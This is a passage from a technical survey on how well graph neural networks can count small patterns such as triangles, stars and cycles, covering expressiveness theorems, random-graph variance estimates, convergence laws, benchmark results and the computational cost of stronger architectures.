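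Later work extended this result to sparser graphs. Anastos, Kwan and Moore (2024), in *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism*, proved that colour refinement identifies G(n, p) with high probability unless p is roughly c/n for some constant c, which keeps the average degree constant as the graph grows. Even then, only connected components that contain a single cycle can make it fail. Two separate triangles and a ring of six are such components, so the familiar pair does occur inside sparse random graphs. Sparser graphs may also need more layers. *Average-case and smoothed analysis of graph isomorphism* (2022) shows that at some densities, different nodes have the same surroundings up to distance two, so two rounds cannot separate them.

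Anastos and colleagues also showed that random edge changes can remove the bad cases. If we flip each pair of nodes in any graph with a probability slightly above ln n/n, adding the edge if it is absent and removing it if it is present, then with high probability colour refinement gives every node its own colour. For 1,000 nodes, this means about 3,450 flips. That is a small change to a graph with 250,000 edges, but it would more than double the number of edges in a sparse network with 2,500. The result is therefore much less reassuring for sparse graphs such as molecules.

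Fingerprints are a poor basis for counting even where they exist. A fingerprint identifies the graph, but the network still has to map it to the right number. There are more than 10^1,300 different graphs with 100 nodes, so a training set contains practically none of them. Similar fingerprints also don't guarantee similar counts, or the reverse. Adding one edge to a graph from G(100, 1/2) creates about 25 triangles in addition to the existing 20,000 or so, but it can also reorder the largest degrees and so change the code of every other node. A network that relied on fingerprints would have to memorise answers, as in the construction by Pellizzoni and colleagues, which stores one for each graph.

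### What the degrees reveal about triangles

A network that doesn't memorise can still use simpler information, especially node degrees. The following calculation estimates how well it can count patterns this way. It roughly approximates what a network might learn and is not a published result about trained networks.

For each pair of nodes u and v, let x_uv be 1 if they share an edge and 0 otherwise, and write x_uv = p + y_uv. The deviation y_uv has mean 0 and variance p(1−p). Three nodes form a triangle if the product of their three x values is 1. Multiplying out these products and adding them over all triples gives the number of triangles:

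$$T=\binom{n}{3}p^3+p^2(n-2)\sum_{uv}y_{uv}+p\sum_{u-v-w}y_{uv}\,y_{vw}+\sum_{uvw}y_{uv}\,y_{vw}\,y_{uw}$$

The first term is the mean. The second, the edge term, depends only on how many edges the graph has. The third adds up products for pairs of possible edges that meet at a node v. The last, the triangle-only term, adds up products that each involve all three sides of a triangle.

The degrees determine the second and third terms exactly. At node v, the deviations add up to D_v = d_v − (n−1)p. Squaring D_v gives each product in the third term twice, plus the squares of the individual deviations. Those squares are (1−p)² for each edge at v and p² for each missing edge, so the degree determines their sum. If p is fixed, a network with one layer of sum aggregation and a sum readout can therefore compute every term except the triangle-only one.

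The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. With q = 1 − p,

$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=\binom{n}{2}(n-2)^2p^5q+3\binom{n}{3}p^4q^2+\binom{n}{3}p^3q^3$$

For graphs with 100 nodes, this gives:

| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of triangles | 20.2 | 20,213 | 138,638 |
| Standard deviation of the number of triangles | 5.8 | 868 | 1,357 |
| Share of variance: edge term | 41% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
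| Share of variance: pairs of edges at a node | 8% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| Share of variance: triangle-only term | 51% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| Standard deviation of the triangle-only term | 4.2 | 50 | 4.2 |

A network that misses only the last term, the triangle-only one, would typically be off by about 4 triangles at p = 0.05 and by about 50 at p = 0.5. Relative to the mean, however, the error falls from 21% to 0.25%, and the normalised squared error falls from 0.51 to 0.003. Whether density makes counting harder therefore depends on the measure. The absolute error is largest at p = 0.5, where the triangle-only term varies most, and falls back to 4 triangles out of almost 140,000 at p = 0.95.

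Each extra edge creates about p²(n−2) triangles. This number is large in dense graphs, so small differences in the number of edges affect the triangle count more than differences in how the edges are arranged. The arrangement matters more in sparse graphs, and the triangle-only term has a larger variance than the edge term once the average degree is below about √(n/3), which is 18 for 1,000 nodes. A random graph with 1,000 nodes and an average degree of 5 contains about 21 triangles on average, roughly the same number as one with 100 nodes and p = 0.05. But in the 1,000-node graph, the triangle-only term makes up 92% of the variance, so a network that relies on degrees does little better than always answering with the average.

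A second layer lets the network extract slightly more information by multiplying the degree deviations at both ends of each pair of nodes and computing the sum of y_uv D_u D_v. This sum contains every triangle-only product three times, for the same reason that the formula for three-edge paths includes triangles. But it also contains a separate product for each of the roughly n⁴/2 possible three-edge paths, and these products act as noise. The sum therefore explains only a fraction 3/n of the triangle-only variance, or 3% for 100 nodes. Other statistics might explain more of the variance, and fingerprints would in principle explain all of it, so the figures in the table are estimates and not lower limits on a network's error.

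In a regular graph, all nodes have the same degree. If all graphs in a dataset also have the same size and degree, an MPNN without node features must give the same output for all of them, although their triangle counts differ. *Canonical labelling of random regular graphs* (Isaev, Makai and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a large random graph of constant degree d contains a triangle as about 1 − exp(−(d−1)³/6). For d = 3 this is 74%, so about a quarter of the graphs have no triangles. The MPNN can do no better than predict the average count for every graph, which gives a normalised squared error of 1.

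A single node feature can change this. Isaev and colleagues proved that in a random regular graph, with high probability, colour refinement gives each node its own colour from every starting colouring with at least two colours. This holds for degrees from some large constant up to n/2, and five rounds are enough if the degree is somewhat larger than √n. Marking one node is therefore enough to separate all of them, though the result is again a fingerprint and not a count. To obtain a starting colouring without outside information, they mark the nodes that lie in the most triangles. They find these nodes with an ordinary algorithm, since an MPNN without features cannot.

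### What averaging does in large graphs

Fingerprints let a network represent a count on graphs of limited size, but the proof may use a different network for each size. In practice, people train one network and apply it to graphs of many sizes. Several theorems describe how a network with fixed weights behaves on larger and larger random graphs.

Adam-Day, Iliant and Ceylan (2023), in *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that sort graphs into two classes, "yes" and "no". They proved that for a fixed p, the probability of a "yes" tends to either 0 or 1 as n grows. For GCNs and networks with mean aggregation, the main conditions are:

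- the node features are independent draws from one distribution without heavy tails;
- the activation functions have a bounded slope, which is true of all the common ones;
- the readout averages over the nodes;
- the limit of this average does not lie exactly on the boundary between the two classes.

The proof uses the fact that averages of many independent values vary little. Suppose each node's feature is a random number between 0 and 1. In a graph with 10,000 nodes and p = 1/2, each node averages about 5,000 features, so after one layer almost all nodes have a value within 0.01 of 0.5. Each later layer averages values that are already nearly equal. The argument works for any fixed weights, so training doesn't change the result.

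Sum aggregation needs a different argument, since sums grow with the number of neighbours. The theorem covers sum networks only if their activation function is constant beyond some point in both directions and the readout takes an average or a maximum. In large graphs the sums pass the points where the activation function becomes constant, so with high probability all nodes end up with the same extreme values. The theorem excludes a few exceptional choices of weights for which the sums cancel out.

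A network covered by the theorem can still answer some yes-or-no questions about triangles correctly. Almost every large graph with a fixed p contains a triangle, so a network that always answers "yes" to whether a graph contains one is almost always right. But the triangle count is above its average in about half of all large graphs, since its distribution is close to normal. A network covered by the theorem gives the same answer for nearly all of these graphs, so it is wrong about half the time on whether the count is above average. It is also wrong about half the time on whether a graph has more edges than average, which is much easier to determine than the number of triangles.

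Adam-Day and colleagues tested networks with random weights on graphs with p = 1/2. For each kind of network, they drew ten sets of weights with one, two and three layers, and classified 32 graphs of each size. Each GCN and mean network gave all the graphs the same classification by about 1,000 nodes. The sum networks needed larger graphs, but they all did the same in tests with up to 100,000 nodes.

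They also proved a partial converse for sum networks whose initial node features are random numbers. Such a network can approximate any property that follows a zero-one law at p = 1/2, for graphs of every size. In the proof, the network counts the nodes. Up to a certain size it effectively memorises the answers, and above that size it always returns the limiting answer.

Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for networks that output numbers, such as class probabilities. As the graphs grow, the output tends to a constant. The theorem applies to mean aggregation, GATs and GCNs, as well as to GPS, a graph transformer in which message passing runs alongside attention over all nodes. It covers many densities:

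| Random graph | Average degree as n grows |
|---|---|
| p tends to a positive constant | proportional to n |
| p = K/n^β, with β between 0 and 1 | grows like n^(1−β) |
| p = K log n/n | grows like log n |
| p = K/n | stays near K |
| Stochastic block model: communities with fixed edge probabilities within and between them | proportional to n |
| Barabási–Albert model: each new node attaches to m earlier ones and prefers those with high degrees | stays near 2m |

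When the average degree grows with the graph, the argument about averages applies again, and the output on most nodes depends only on the node's own features, not on the structure of the graph. When the average degree stays bounded, a node's output does reflect its surroundings, but the share of nodes with each kind of surroundings converges as the graph grows, and so does the average over the graph. Triangles have little effect on this average in large graphs because few nodes are in one. At p = 5/n, the expected number of triangles is about 21 however large the graph is, so in a graph with 10,000 nodes, typically only about 60 nodes are in a triangle.

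The density has to follow a consistent rule as n increases. If p alternates between 1/2 and 1/n, the share of isolated nodes alternates between almost 0 and about 37%, and the output of a network that computes this share does not converge.

In the experiments, the networks had three layers, five output classes and random weights. For each size up to 10,000 nodes, they were run on 100 graphs from Erdős–Rényi models with p = 0.1, log n/n and 1/(50n), from a block model and from a Barabási–Albert model. All the networks converged, but those with attention converged more slowly and varied more, presumably because they give some nodes much more weight than others. Mean networks also converged, though more slowly, on planar graphs with 1,000 to 90,000 nodes from the *TIGER-Alaska* geographic dataset. These graphs do not come from any of the models in the theorem. The networks were untrained, so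 the experiments don't show how quickly a trained one would converge.

Even extra information about cycles does not prevent convergence. One version of GPS gives each node the probabilities that a random walk starting there is back after one step, two steps and so on. In two separate triangles, a walk returns after three steps with probability 1/4, while in a ring of six nodes it never does, so this version can distinguish the two graphs, which no MPNN without features can do. But in a large dense random graph, the probability of returning after three steps is close to 1/n for every node. The return probabilities still contain information about triangles, but on a scale that shrinks as the graph grows, and the output also converges.

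### Counts that grow without limit

An output that tends to a constant cannot match a count that keeps growing. At p = 1/2, the average number of triangles rises from about 20,000 for 100 nodes to 20.8 million for 1,000. If p is the same for all graphs, the network can predict the share of triples that are triangles, which is close to p³, and this share can be multiplied by the number of triples. However, a constant would work just as well as the network's prediction. If p varies, the method fails because averaging hides p from the network. In the 2024 experiments, each network tended to the same output for p = 0.1 as for p = log n/n. With 10,000 nodes, the average number of triangles is about 167 million for p = 0.1 and about 130 for p = log n/n.

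Sum aggregation does not have this problem, since a single layer recovers the degrees and hence the density. If the activation function and the readout are also unbounded, neither theorem applies. This is true of the network from the first section that counts 3-stars exactly, and of GIN with the common activation function ReLU and a sum readout. Adam-Day and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that adding sums to their framework makes the values diverge, as a count must, and that functions with jumps, such as thresholds, also fall outside it. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) finds a similar ranking when each graph size may have its own network, with sum aggregation strictly more expressive than the mean, and the mean strictly more expressive than the maximum. Sums can check whether at least k neighbours have some property, means whether at least a given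 fraction do, and maxima only whether any neighbour does.

Sums converge in a weaker sense. Benedikt and Zhukovskii (2026), in *A logical approach to concentration*, study a formal language for graph calculations with sums, averages, maxima and minima. It can express the number of triangles, so it is stronger than message passing. They prove that, for a fixed p, every quantity in this language either is 0 with high probability or has a ratio to its mean that tends to 1. With slightly stricter rules for combining values, the mean also grows like c·n^γ for some constants c and γ. For triangles, γ is 3 and c is p³/6.

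A model that only counts the nodes and outputs the average triangle count for that size and a known p has a Q-error close to 1 on large dense random graphs, although it ignores every edge. This happens because the counts vary little relative to their mean. In the table above, the standard deviation of the triangle count at 100 nodes is 4.3% of the mean for p = 0.5, compared with 29% for p = 0.05. A test on dense random graphs of one density can therefore make a model look accurate when it has learned nothing about triangles.

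The theorem depends on restricting subtraction, as Benedikt and Zhukovskii show with the number of edges. Subtracting the leading part of that number leaves a remainder that is of order n and approximately normal, so it varies by as much as its typical size and does not converge. The triangle-only term is a remainder of this kind. Ordinary networks can subtract because they use negative weights, so the theorem does not cover all sum networks. It also leaves open whether a sum network could estimate the triangle-only term.

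Other extensions concern sparse graphs. *Convergence Laws for Extensions of First-Order Logic with Averaging* (Adam-Day, Benedikt and Larrauri, 2025) adds maxima over all nodes to a language with averages, which allows it to express whether a pattern occurs at all. At a constant p, every quantity still tends to a constant. At p = c/n, the distribution of each quantity converges, but its value can still differ between graphs. For example, at c = 2, about 74% of large graphs contain a triangle. At some densities in between, where p = n^(−α) for a rational α between 0 and 1, even the distribution may not converge. This language can express more than an MPNN, so these exceptions do not prove that any MPNN behaves this way.

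Pluska and Malhotra (2025), in *On Local Limits of Sparse Random Graphs*, asked when the error rate of an MPNN that classifies nodes on one large graph is a reliable guide to its error rate on others of the same kind. It is reliable for every possible MPNN if and only if, for any fixed number of rounds of colour refinement, the share of nodes with each colour converges as the graphs grow. This requires the number of edges to grow no faster than the number of nodes, which rules out dense random graphs.

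The paper's example is a network that decides whether a node's degree is even or odd. Suppose it is right for all degrees below t and wrong for all others. It makes no mistakes on a graph with t nodes, since no degree can reach t. But it is wrong for almost every node in a much larger graph with the same p, because almost all degrees there exceed t. The theorem requires reliability for every possible MPNN, including contrived ones like this, so it doesn't imply that a network trained in the usual way must fail on dense graphs.

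Reliability in this sense also does not mean that a network can count. Pluska and Malhotra describe graphs that consist of separate triangles if the number of nodes is a multiple of three, and of one large ring otherwise. Every node has the same colour in all of these graphs, so the condition holds and error rates carry over from one graph to the next. They carry over only because the theorem covers only labels that an MPNN can compute, and an MPNN cannot compute whether a node lies in a triangle.

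## Controlled experiments with small patterns in synthetic graphs

Proofs about expressiveness describe what a network can compute with the best possible weights, and the calculations for random graphs estimate how much of a count a network can predict from the degrees. Training may find weights that perform worse than either suggests. In 2020, Chen and colleagues trained eight architectures to count patterns in small random graphs and measured how well they did. Later benchmarks still use graphs of the same kind.

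### Stars and triangles in graphs of 10 to 30 nodes

Chen and colleagues made two datasets of 5,000 graphs each. The first contains Erdős–Rényi graphs with 10 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3, which have on average 13.5 edges and about three triangles. For the second, they generated random regular graphs in four equally likely classes: 10 or 15 nodes of degree 6, and 20 or 30 nodes of degree 5. They deleted as many random edges from each graph as it has nodes, so the degrees are no longer all equal. The average degree is 4 in the two smaller classes and 3 in the two larger ones, and the share of possible edges that are present ranges from 44% at 10 nodes to 10% at 30.

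The networks were trained on 30% of the graphs and tested on half. The five tasks were the subgraph count of 3-stars and the induced counts of triangles, triangles with a tail (one extra edge to a fourth node), diamonds (a cycle of four nodes with one chord) and triangles with particular node colours. Two of the architectures, 2-IGN and PPGN, work on a matrix with one entry for every pair of nodes. Chen and colleagues proved that 2-IGN is exactly as powerful as colour refinement, whereas PPGN has the power of 3-WL. Deep LRP, their own design, examines small groups of neighbouring nodes. In these experiments, GraphSAGE uses a recurrent network to process a node's neighbours one after another instead of averaging them.

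Each architecture trained five times from different random starting weights. The table shows the normalised squared error of the best run, with the median run in brackets:

| Architecture | Triangles, Erdős–Rényi | Triangles, near-regular | 3-stars, Erdős–Rényi | 3-stars, near-regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.678 (0.827) | 1.82 (2.05) | 0.436 (0.455) | 2.63 (2.80) |
| GIN | 0.123 (0.125) | 0.470 (0.474) | 0.00016 (0.00034) | 0.00037 (0.00047) |
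| GraphSAGE | 0.131 (0.148) | 0.362 (0.521) | <0.00001 (0.00002) | <0.00001 (<0.00001) |
| 2-IGN | 0.098 (0.985) | 0.262 (0.596) | 0.00054 (0.051) | 0.012 (0.328) |
| PPGN | <0.00001 (<0.00001) | <0.00001 (0.00004) | 0.00004 (0.00006) | 0.00008 (0.00010) |
| Deep LRP | 0.00003 (0.00005) | <0.00001 (<0.00001) | 0.00001 (0.00004) | <0.00001 (<0.00001) |

The results for GIN, the MPNN with sum aggregation, are consistent with the theorems. On the Erdős–Rényi graphs, its typical error is 0.22 stars, compared with an average of about 23 per graph, and 0.95 triangles, compared with an average of about three. Always predicting the average would give a typical error of 2.7 triangles. PPGN's typical error is below 0.002 triangles even in the median run, so rounding its output to the nearest whole number would give the exact count.

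The variance formula for triangles in random graphs explains the size of GIN's error. For n = 10 and p = 0.3, it gives a variance of 7.44, close to the 7.34 that Chen and colleagues measured in their dataset. The number of edges explains 66% of this variance, pairs of edges at a node explain 19%, and the triangle-only term makes up the remaining 15%. A network that made the best possible use of degrees alone would therefore have an error of 0.15. GIN's error is 0.12, perhaps because its later layers use the weak additional signal in the degrees of adjacent nodes. It behaves like a network that estimates triangle counts well from degrees. GCN's error is 0.68, worse than the 0.34 expected from a model that only counts edges.

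Limited expressiveness explains less of the error on the near-regular graphs. By a rough calculation, the four classes average about 8, 7, 2.6 and 2.5 triangles, and differences between classes account for about 70% of the variance. A model that identified the class from the number of nodes and predicted the class average would therefore have an error of about 0.3. A network with a sum readout can easily count nodes, yet GIN's error is 0.47. Some of that error evidently comes from training rather than limited expressiveness.

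GCN's scores on these graphs, between 1.8 and 2.8, are a clearer case. The theorem that MPNNs can count stars applies to the general MPNN template, and GCN lacks part of that ability because its weighting hides the degree in regular graphs without node features. But this limitation cannot explain scores far above 1, because any network whose last layer includes a constant term can ignore the graph and output the average training count, which scores about 1. The rest of GCN's error must come from training or poor generalisation. The same is true of 2-IGN's error on stars. 2-IGN can provably count them, and its best run on the near-regular graphs came fairly close, scoring 0.012, but its median run scored 0.33.

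Chen and colleagues published results on the other three patterns only for PPGN and two versions of LRP. In its best runs, Deep LRP's error stayed below 0.0002 on all three patterns in both datasets. PPGN had larger errors, and on diamonds in the Erdős–Rényi graphs its error was 0.021 in the best run and 0.13 in the median run. In general, 3-WL cannot count induced patterns with four nodes, and the standard example is a pair of 16-node graphs. In the rook's graph, the nodes are the squares of a 4 × 4 chessboard, and two squares share an edge if they lie in the same row or column. The other is the Shrikhande graph. Both have 48 edges, and each edge belongs to exactly two triangles, which together form a diamond, so both graphs contain 48 diamonds as subgraphs. In the rook's graph, every diamond lies inside a four-clique formed by a row or column, so none is induced. The Shrikhande graph has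 no four-cliques, so all 48 are induced.

But the Erdős–Rényi graphs have only ten nodes, so pairs like this are unlikely to explain PPGN's errors. PPGN's best score on coloured triangles in the near-regular graphs was 0.43, although 3-WL can count every pattern with three nodes. Training seems the more likely cause in both cases.

All eight architectures used the same graphs, so differences in the training data cannot explain the gaps in their scores. But the test graphs have the same sizes and densities as the training graphs, so a network can score well by exploiting relationships that hold only at those sizes and densities. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with 10 nodes and p = 0.3, one extra edge adds 0.72 triangles on average. With 100 nodes and p = 0.5, it adds 24.5. A network that had learned only the first rate would be wrong by a factor of 34 on the larger graphs, and this experiment would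 not detect the error. The counts are also too small to test how a regression model handles very large targets.

### Larger patterns, and counts at single nodes

The experiments in *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* keep the competing networks more alike. An MPNN and three stronger networks all use GIN-style layers, five of them, with about 315,000 parameters in total. Each trained for 1,200 epochs, and the results are averages over four runs. The three stronger networks keep a state for every ordered pair of nodes (u, v) and differ in how they update it:

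- A subgraph GNN adds up the states of (u, w) for all neighbours w of v. This amounts to running an MPNN on the graph once for each marked node u.
- A local 2-GNN also adds up the states of (w, v) for all neighbours w of u, so both nodes of the pair can move.
- A local 2-FGNN combines the states of (u, w) and (w, v) before adding, for every w that is a neighbour of u or v.

One set of tasks asks for homomorphism counts of eight patterns: three for the whole graph, two for each node and three for each edge. The networks predict standardised counts, so an error of 1 corresponds to one standard deviation, and the measure is the mean absolute error. If the counts are roughly normal, always predicting the average scores about 0.8. For the three whole-graph patterns, *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* gives the following errors, where an asterisk marks patterns that the architecture provably cannot count:

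| Architecture | First pattern | Second pattern | Third pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | 0.300* | 0.233* | 0.254* |
| Subgraph GNN | 0.011 | 0.015* | 0.012* |
| Local 2-GNN | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010* |
| Local 2-FGNN | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

The second and third patterns are more complicated than triangles, four-cycles or diamonds. A subgraph GNN can count those three because removing one node turns each of them into a forest.

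The MPNN's errors are much larger than those of the other networks, which matches the theory. Among the stronger networks, whether a network can count a pattern in theory has little to do with its error. The subgraph GNN has an error of 0.012 on a pattern it cannot count and 0.011 on one it can, presumably because graphs that would expose the difference are rare in the dataset. The errors match the theory better for counts at single nodes, where the subgraph GNN has an error of 0.004 on the pattern it can count and 0.058 on the one it cannot.

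The benchmark's other tasks are ordinary subgraph counts of cycles, with and without chords. For plain cycles the errors are:

| Architecture and task | 3 nodes | 4 nodes | 5 nodes | 6 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN, whole graph | 0.358 | 0.208 | 0.188 | 0.146 |
| Subgraph GNN, whole graph | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| Local 2-GNN, whole graph | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| MPNN, each node | 0.600 | 0.413 | 0.300 | 0.207 |
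| Subgraph GNN, each node | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.082 |
| Local 2-GNN, each node | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.023 |

When the subgraph GNN counts cycles through a single node, its error jumps from 0.005 for four-node cycles to 0.092 for five-node cycles, which matches the limit predicted by theory. The limit comes from the patterns produced by merging nodes of a cycle. In a five-cycle w–a–b–c–d–w counted at the marked node w, merging w's two neighbours, a and d, produces a triangle attached to w by a single edge. The network cannot count this triangle because it doesn't contain w. Merging nodes of a four-cycle never produces a cycle. A local 2-GNN can count cycles of up to seven nodes through any node or edge, and its error shows no such jump.

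The MPNN cannot count cycles, whatever their length, yet its error falls as they get longer, probably because the number of long cycles depends more on the number of edges, which an MPNN can easily determine. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with 10 nodes and p = 0.3, for example, the variance of a cycle count contains a term that involves all edges of the cycle jointly, like the triangle-only term. The ratio of this term to the variance explained by the number of edges is 0.23 for triangles, 0.057 for four-cycles and 0.007 for six-cycles. The stronger networks, by contrast, find longer cycles harder to count, even though they can in theory count these too.

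The readout probably adds to the MPNN's errors on whole graphs. It averages over the nodes, so an MPNN cannot recover the number of nodes. The other networks can, because they first add up the states of (u, v) over all v. If the graphs differ in size, as in the second dataset of Chen and colleagues, this puts the MPNN at a disadvantage unrelated to cycles. The tasks at single nodes do not use this readout, and the MPNN's errors there are even larger.

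### Near-zero errors with FloydNet

Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, report errors of at most 0.001 on every task in this benchmark. Their network is named after the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds shortest routes by repeatedly checking whether going through some node j shortens the route from i to k. FloydNet likewise keeps a state for every ordered pair of nodes (i, k). In each layer, it combines the states of (i, j) and (j, k) into one candidate for every node j. It then weights the candidates by their relevance to the current state of (i, k) and adds their weighted average to that state.

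Like mean aggregation, a weighted average alone does not preserve counts. FloydNet can include an artificial node with a unique feature, which can reveal the total number of nodes in the same way as the marked node in the theorems about mean networks.

Architecture only partly explains FloydNet's near-zero errors on whole graphs. On the original training set, its training error quickly fell to zero, but its errors on new graphs were between 0.005 and 0.01. These were about the same as the local 2-GNN's errors and slightly larger than the local 2-FGNN's on the three homomorphism tasks. Yu and colleagues then generated 50,000 new training graphs for the whole-graph tasks, and the errors fell to almost zero. The training sets of Chen and colleagues had 1,500 graphs each. FloydNet also has 32 layers, while the other networks have five. No published results are available for the other networks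 trained on the larger set, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain. Yu and colleagues did not use the additional graphs for the counts at single nodes and edges, where FloydNet's errors all round to 0.000.

FloydNet is at most as powerful as 3-WL, but its nearly perfect counts in random graphs do not show this limit. The limit appears on BREC, a benchmark of 400 pairs of different graphs, many of them built to be hard to tell apart. FloydNet separates 270 pairs (67.5%), exactly the same ones as 3-WL, and gives the same output for both graphs in each of the other 130. Versions that keep states for triples and quadruples of nodes separate 95.0% and 99.8% of the pairs, respectively.

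### How stronger networks find triangles

The messages in an MPNN do not record which neighbours of a node are adjacent to each other. Stronger architectures keep this information in several ways.

PPGN, which Haggai Maron and colleagues introduced in 2019, multiplies matrices. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. Entry (i, j) of the product A·A is the number of common neighbours of i and j. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of A keeps this number only for pairs that share an edge, and the resulting entries add up to six times the number of triangles. In the two triangles, the twelve ordered pairs with an edge each have one common neighbour, so the sum is 12 and the count is 2. In the ring of six, adjacent nodes have no common neighbours, so the sum is 0. PPGN also applies a small neural network to every entry between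 multiplications. It has the power of the 3-WL test, which is enough to count all paths and cycles with up to seven nodes as subgraphs.

Subgraph GNNs use marks instead. To save computation, many run the MPNN only on the subgraph within some distance of each node. I²-GNN, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2023, marks the central node and one of its neighbours, with a separate run for each neighbour. The second mark solves the problem with the five-cycle. Merging a and d leaves a triangle that does not contain w, but it does contain a, which one of the runs marks because a is a neighbour of w. I²-GNN can provably count cycles of up to six nodes through any given node.

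LRP reads the edges inside these neighbourhoods directly instead of passing messages. The version that Chen and colleagues tested takes a node and three of its neighbours and reads the complete table of edges among the four. It does this for every choice of three neighbours in every order, applies the same small neural network to each table and averages the results. A learned factor that depends on the node's degree can convert the average back into a total. This covers patterns of up to four nodes in which one node is adjacent to all the others, such as 3-stars, triangles with a tail, diamonds and four-cliques. Four-cycles have no such node, so they require a version that includes nodes two steps away.

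Behrooz Tahmasebi, Derek Lim and Stefanie Jegelka proposed a recursive method. For each node v, the network extracts the neighbourhood, deletes v and labels the nodes that were adjacent to it. It repeats this for every remaining node. After k − 1 deletions, the labels on the last node and on the deleted ones describe all edges among k nodes, so the network can count any induced pattern with k nodes if the neighbourhoods are large enough to contain it. Each additional node in the pattern adds a level of recursion, which multiplies the computation by the size of a neighbourhood.

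In *Message Passing on the Edge*, Barceló, Jogl and colleagues (2026) move the states from the nodes to the edges. In their EB-GNN, each edge (u, v) has one state for each direction. An update uses the states of all edges at u, the states of all edges at v and, for every common neighbour y, the states of (u, y) and (v, y) as a pair. There is one such pair for each triangle that contains the edge.

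Barceló and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two graphs, each of 16 nodes arranged in a circle. In the first graph, every node has edges to the nodes one, two and four places away in both directions. In the second, the distances are one, three and four. Every node in both graphs has degree 6 and lies in six triangles, so giving each node its triangle count as a feature would not help an MPNN tell the graphs apart. But every edge in the second graph lies in two triangles, while the edges in the first graph that span four places lie in only one. EB-GNN therefore separates the graphs after one round.

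More generally, Barceló and colleagues prove that EB-GNN can separate any two graphs that differ in the homomorphism count of some chordal pattern of treewidth at most two. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has a chord. These patterns include trees, triangles and triangles glued together along edges, so EB-GNN can distinguish graphs by their subgraph counts of triangles and diamonds. It cannot always do so for four-cycles. For example, it gives the same output for two separate rings of four nodes as for one ring of eight, although the first graph contains two four-cycles and the second none. Neither graph contains a triangle and every node has degree 2, so all edges in both graphs have the same state in every layer.

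Paolino, Maskey and colleagues designed r-loopy networks to count cycles. In these networks, a node also receives messages along paths of up to r edges that connect two of its neighbours without passing through the node. The node and such a path form a cycle of up to r + 2 nodes, and the networks can provably count all cycles up to this length. They can also count homomorphisms of cactus graphs, in which no edge belongs to more than one cycle. No fixed level of the k-WL test can separate all the graphs that these networks can, nor can these networks separate all the graphs that the k-WL test can.

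Another option is to change the network's inputs and leave the network as it is. ESC-GNN, published by Yan and colleagues in 2023, extracts neighbourhoods as a subgraph GNN does, but only once, before training. It records structural information about each neighbourhood, such as the distances of its nodes from the marked nodes, and adds this to the features of the original graph. An ordinary MPNN then runs on that graph, so no layer has to process the neighbourhoods again. The designer has to decide in advance which information to record.

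Random inputs require no such choice. Kanatsoulis and Ribeiro showed in 2024 that MPNNs can learn to count cycles and near-cliques if each node starts with random numbers. The simplest version of the idea for triangles goes like this:

1. Each node draws +1 or −1 at random.
2. In each of three layers, every node replaces its value with the sum of its neighbours' values.
3. Each node multiplies the result by the number it drew at the start, and the readout adds up these products.

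Every three-step walk contributes the product of the numbers at its two ends. If the walk returns to its starting node, the product is 1. Otherwise it is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages zero. The expected total is therefore the number of closed three-step walks, which is six times the number of triangles. In a single triangle, the total is 24 if all three nodes draw the same number, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so the average is 6.

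This method removes the limit on expressiveness but introduces noise. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with 100 nodes and p = 1/2, the estimate from a single draw is typically off by about 29,000 triangles, while the true count is about 20,000. Reducing the error to 1% of the count would require averaging roughly 20,000 draws. A trained network could combine the draws better, for example by first estimating the count from the node degrees.

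### What density does to the cost

Most of these methods are cheap in sparse graphs because a node has few neighbours, and those neighbours have few edges among themselves. The table compares the approximate number of elementary steps in one layer for two random graphs with 1,000 nodes, one with an average degree of 5 and one with p = 1/2:

| Operation | Average degree 5 | p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
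| Messages along edges (MPNN) | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Search for common neighbours of every edge (EB-GNN) | 12,000 | 120 million |
| Ordered triples of neighbours (LRP) | 125,000 | 124 billion |
| MPNN on the whole graph for each marked node (subgraph GNN) | 5 million | 500 million |
| The same for each marked pair of neighbours (two marks) | 25 million | 250 billion |
| All triples of nodes (PPGN, FloydNet) | 1 billion | 1 billion |

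The dense graph has 100 times as many edges, so an MPNN needs 100 times as much computation. LRP needs a million times as much, because the number of ordered triples of neighbours increases with the cube of the degree. In small sparse graphs, the difference in computation between LRP and an MPNN is modest. On a dataset of molecules with about 25 atoms each, Chen and colleagues needed about 82 seconds for one pass through the training data with Deep LRP and 26 seconds with GIN.

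Extracting neighbourhoods saves a lot of computation in the sparse graph, where only about 30 other nodes, or 3% of the graph, lie within two steps of a node. An MPNN with marks can therefore run on one small piece at a time. In the dense graph, a node and its direct neighbours make up half of all nodes and contain about 63,000 of the 250,000 edges, so extracting them reduces the work by only a factor of four. Extracting everything within two steps saves nothing, because any two nodes almost certainly have a common neighbour and two steps therefore reach the whole graph. The network then processes 1,000 complete copies of the graph, or 500,000 if it marks a node and a neighbour each time.

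EB-GNN avoids these copies and needs memory only in proportion to the number of edges, m. To find the common neighbours of an edge's endpoints, it goes through the neighbours of the endpoint with the lower degree. A layer then takes time proportional to at most α·m, where α is the arboricity, the smallest number of forests that together contain all edges of the graph. A star is a forest, so its arboricity is 1 even if the centre has a million neighbours. A forest on n nodes has at most n − 1 edges, so α is at least m/(n − 1), which is 250 for the dense graph in the table. Large real networks often have a much lower arboricity. Barceló and colleagues cite a collection of 39 datasets, the largest with 3.7 million nodes, in which the arboricity never exceeds 201 and is below 60 in 32 of them.

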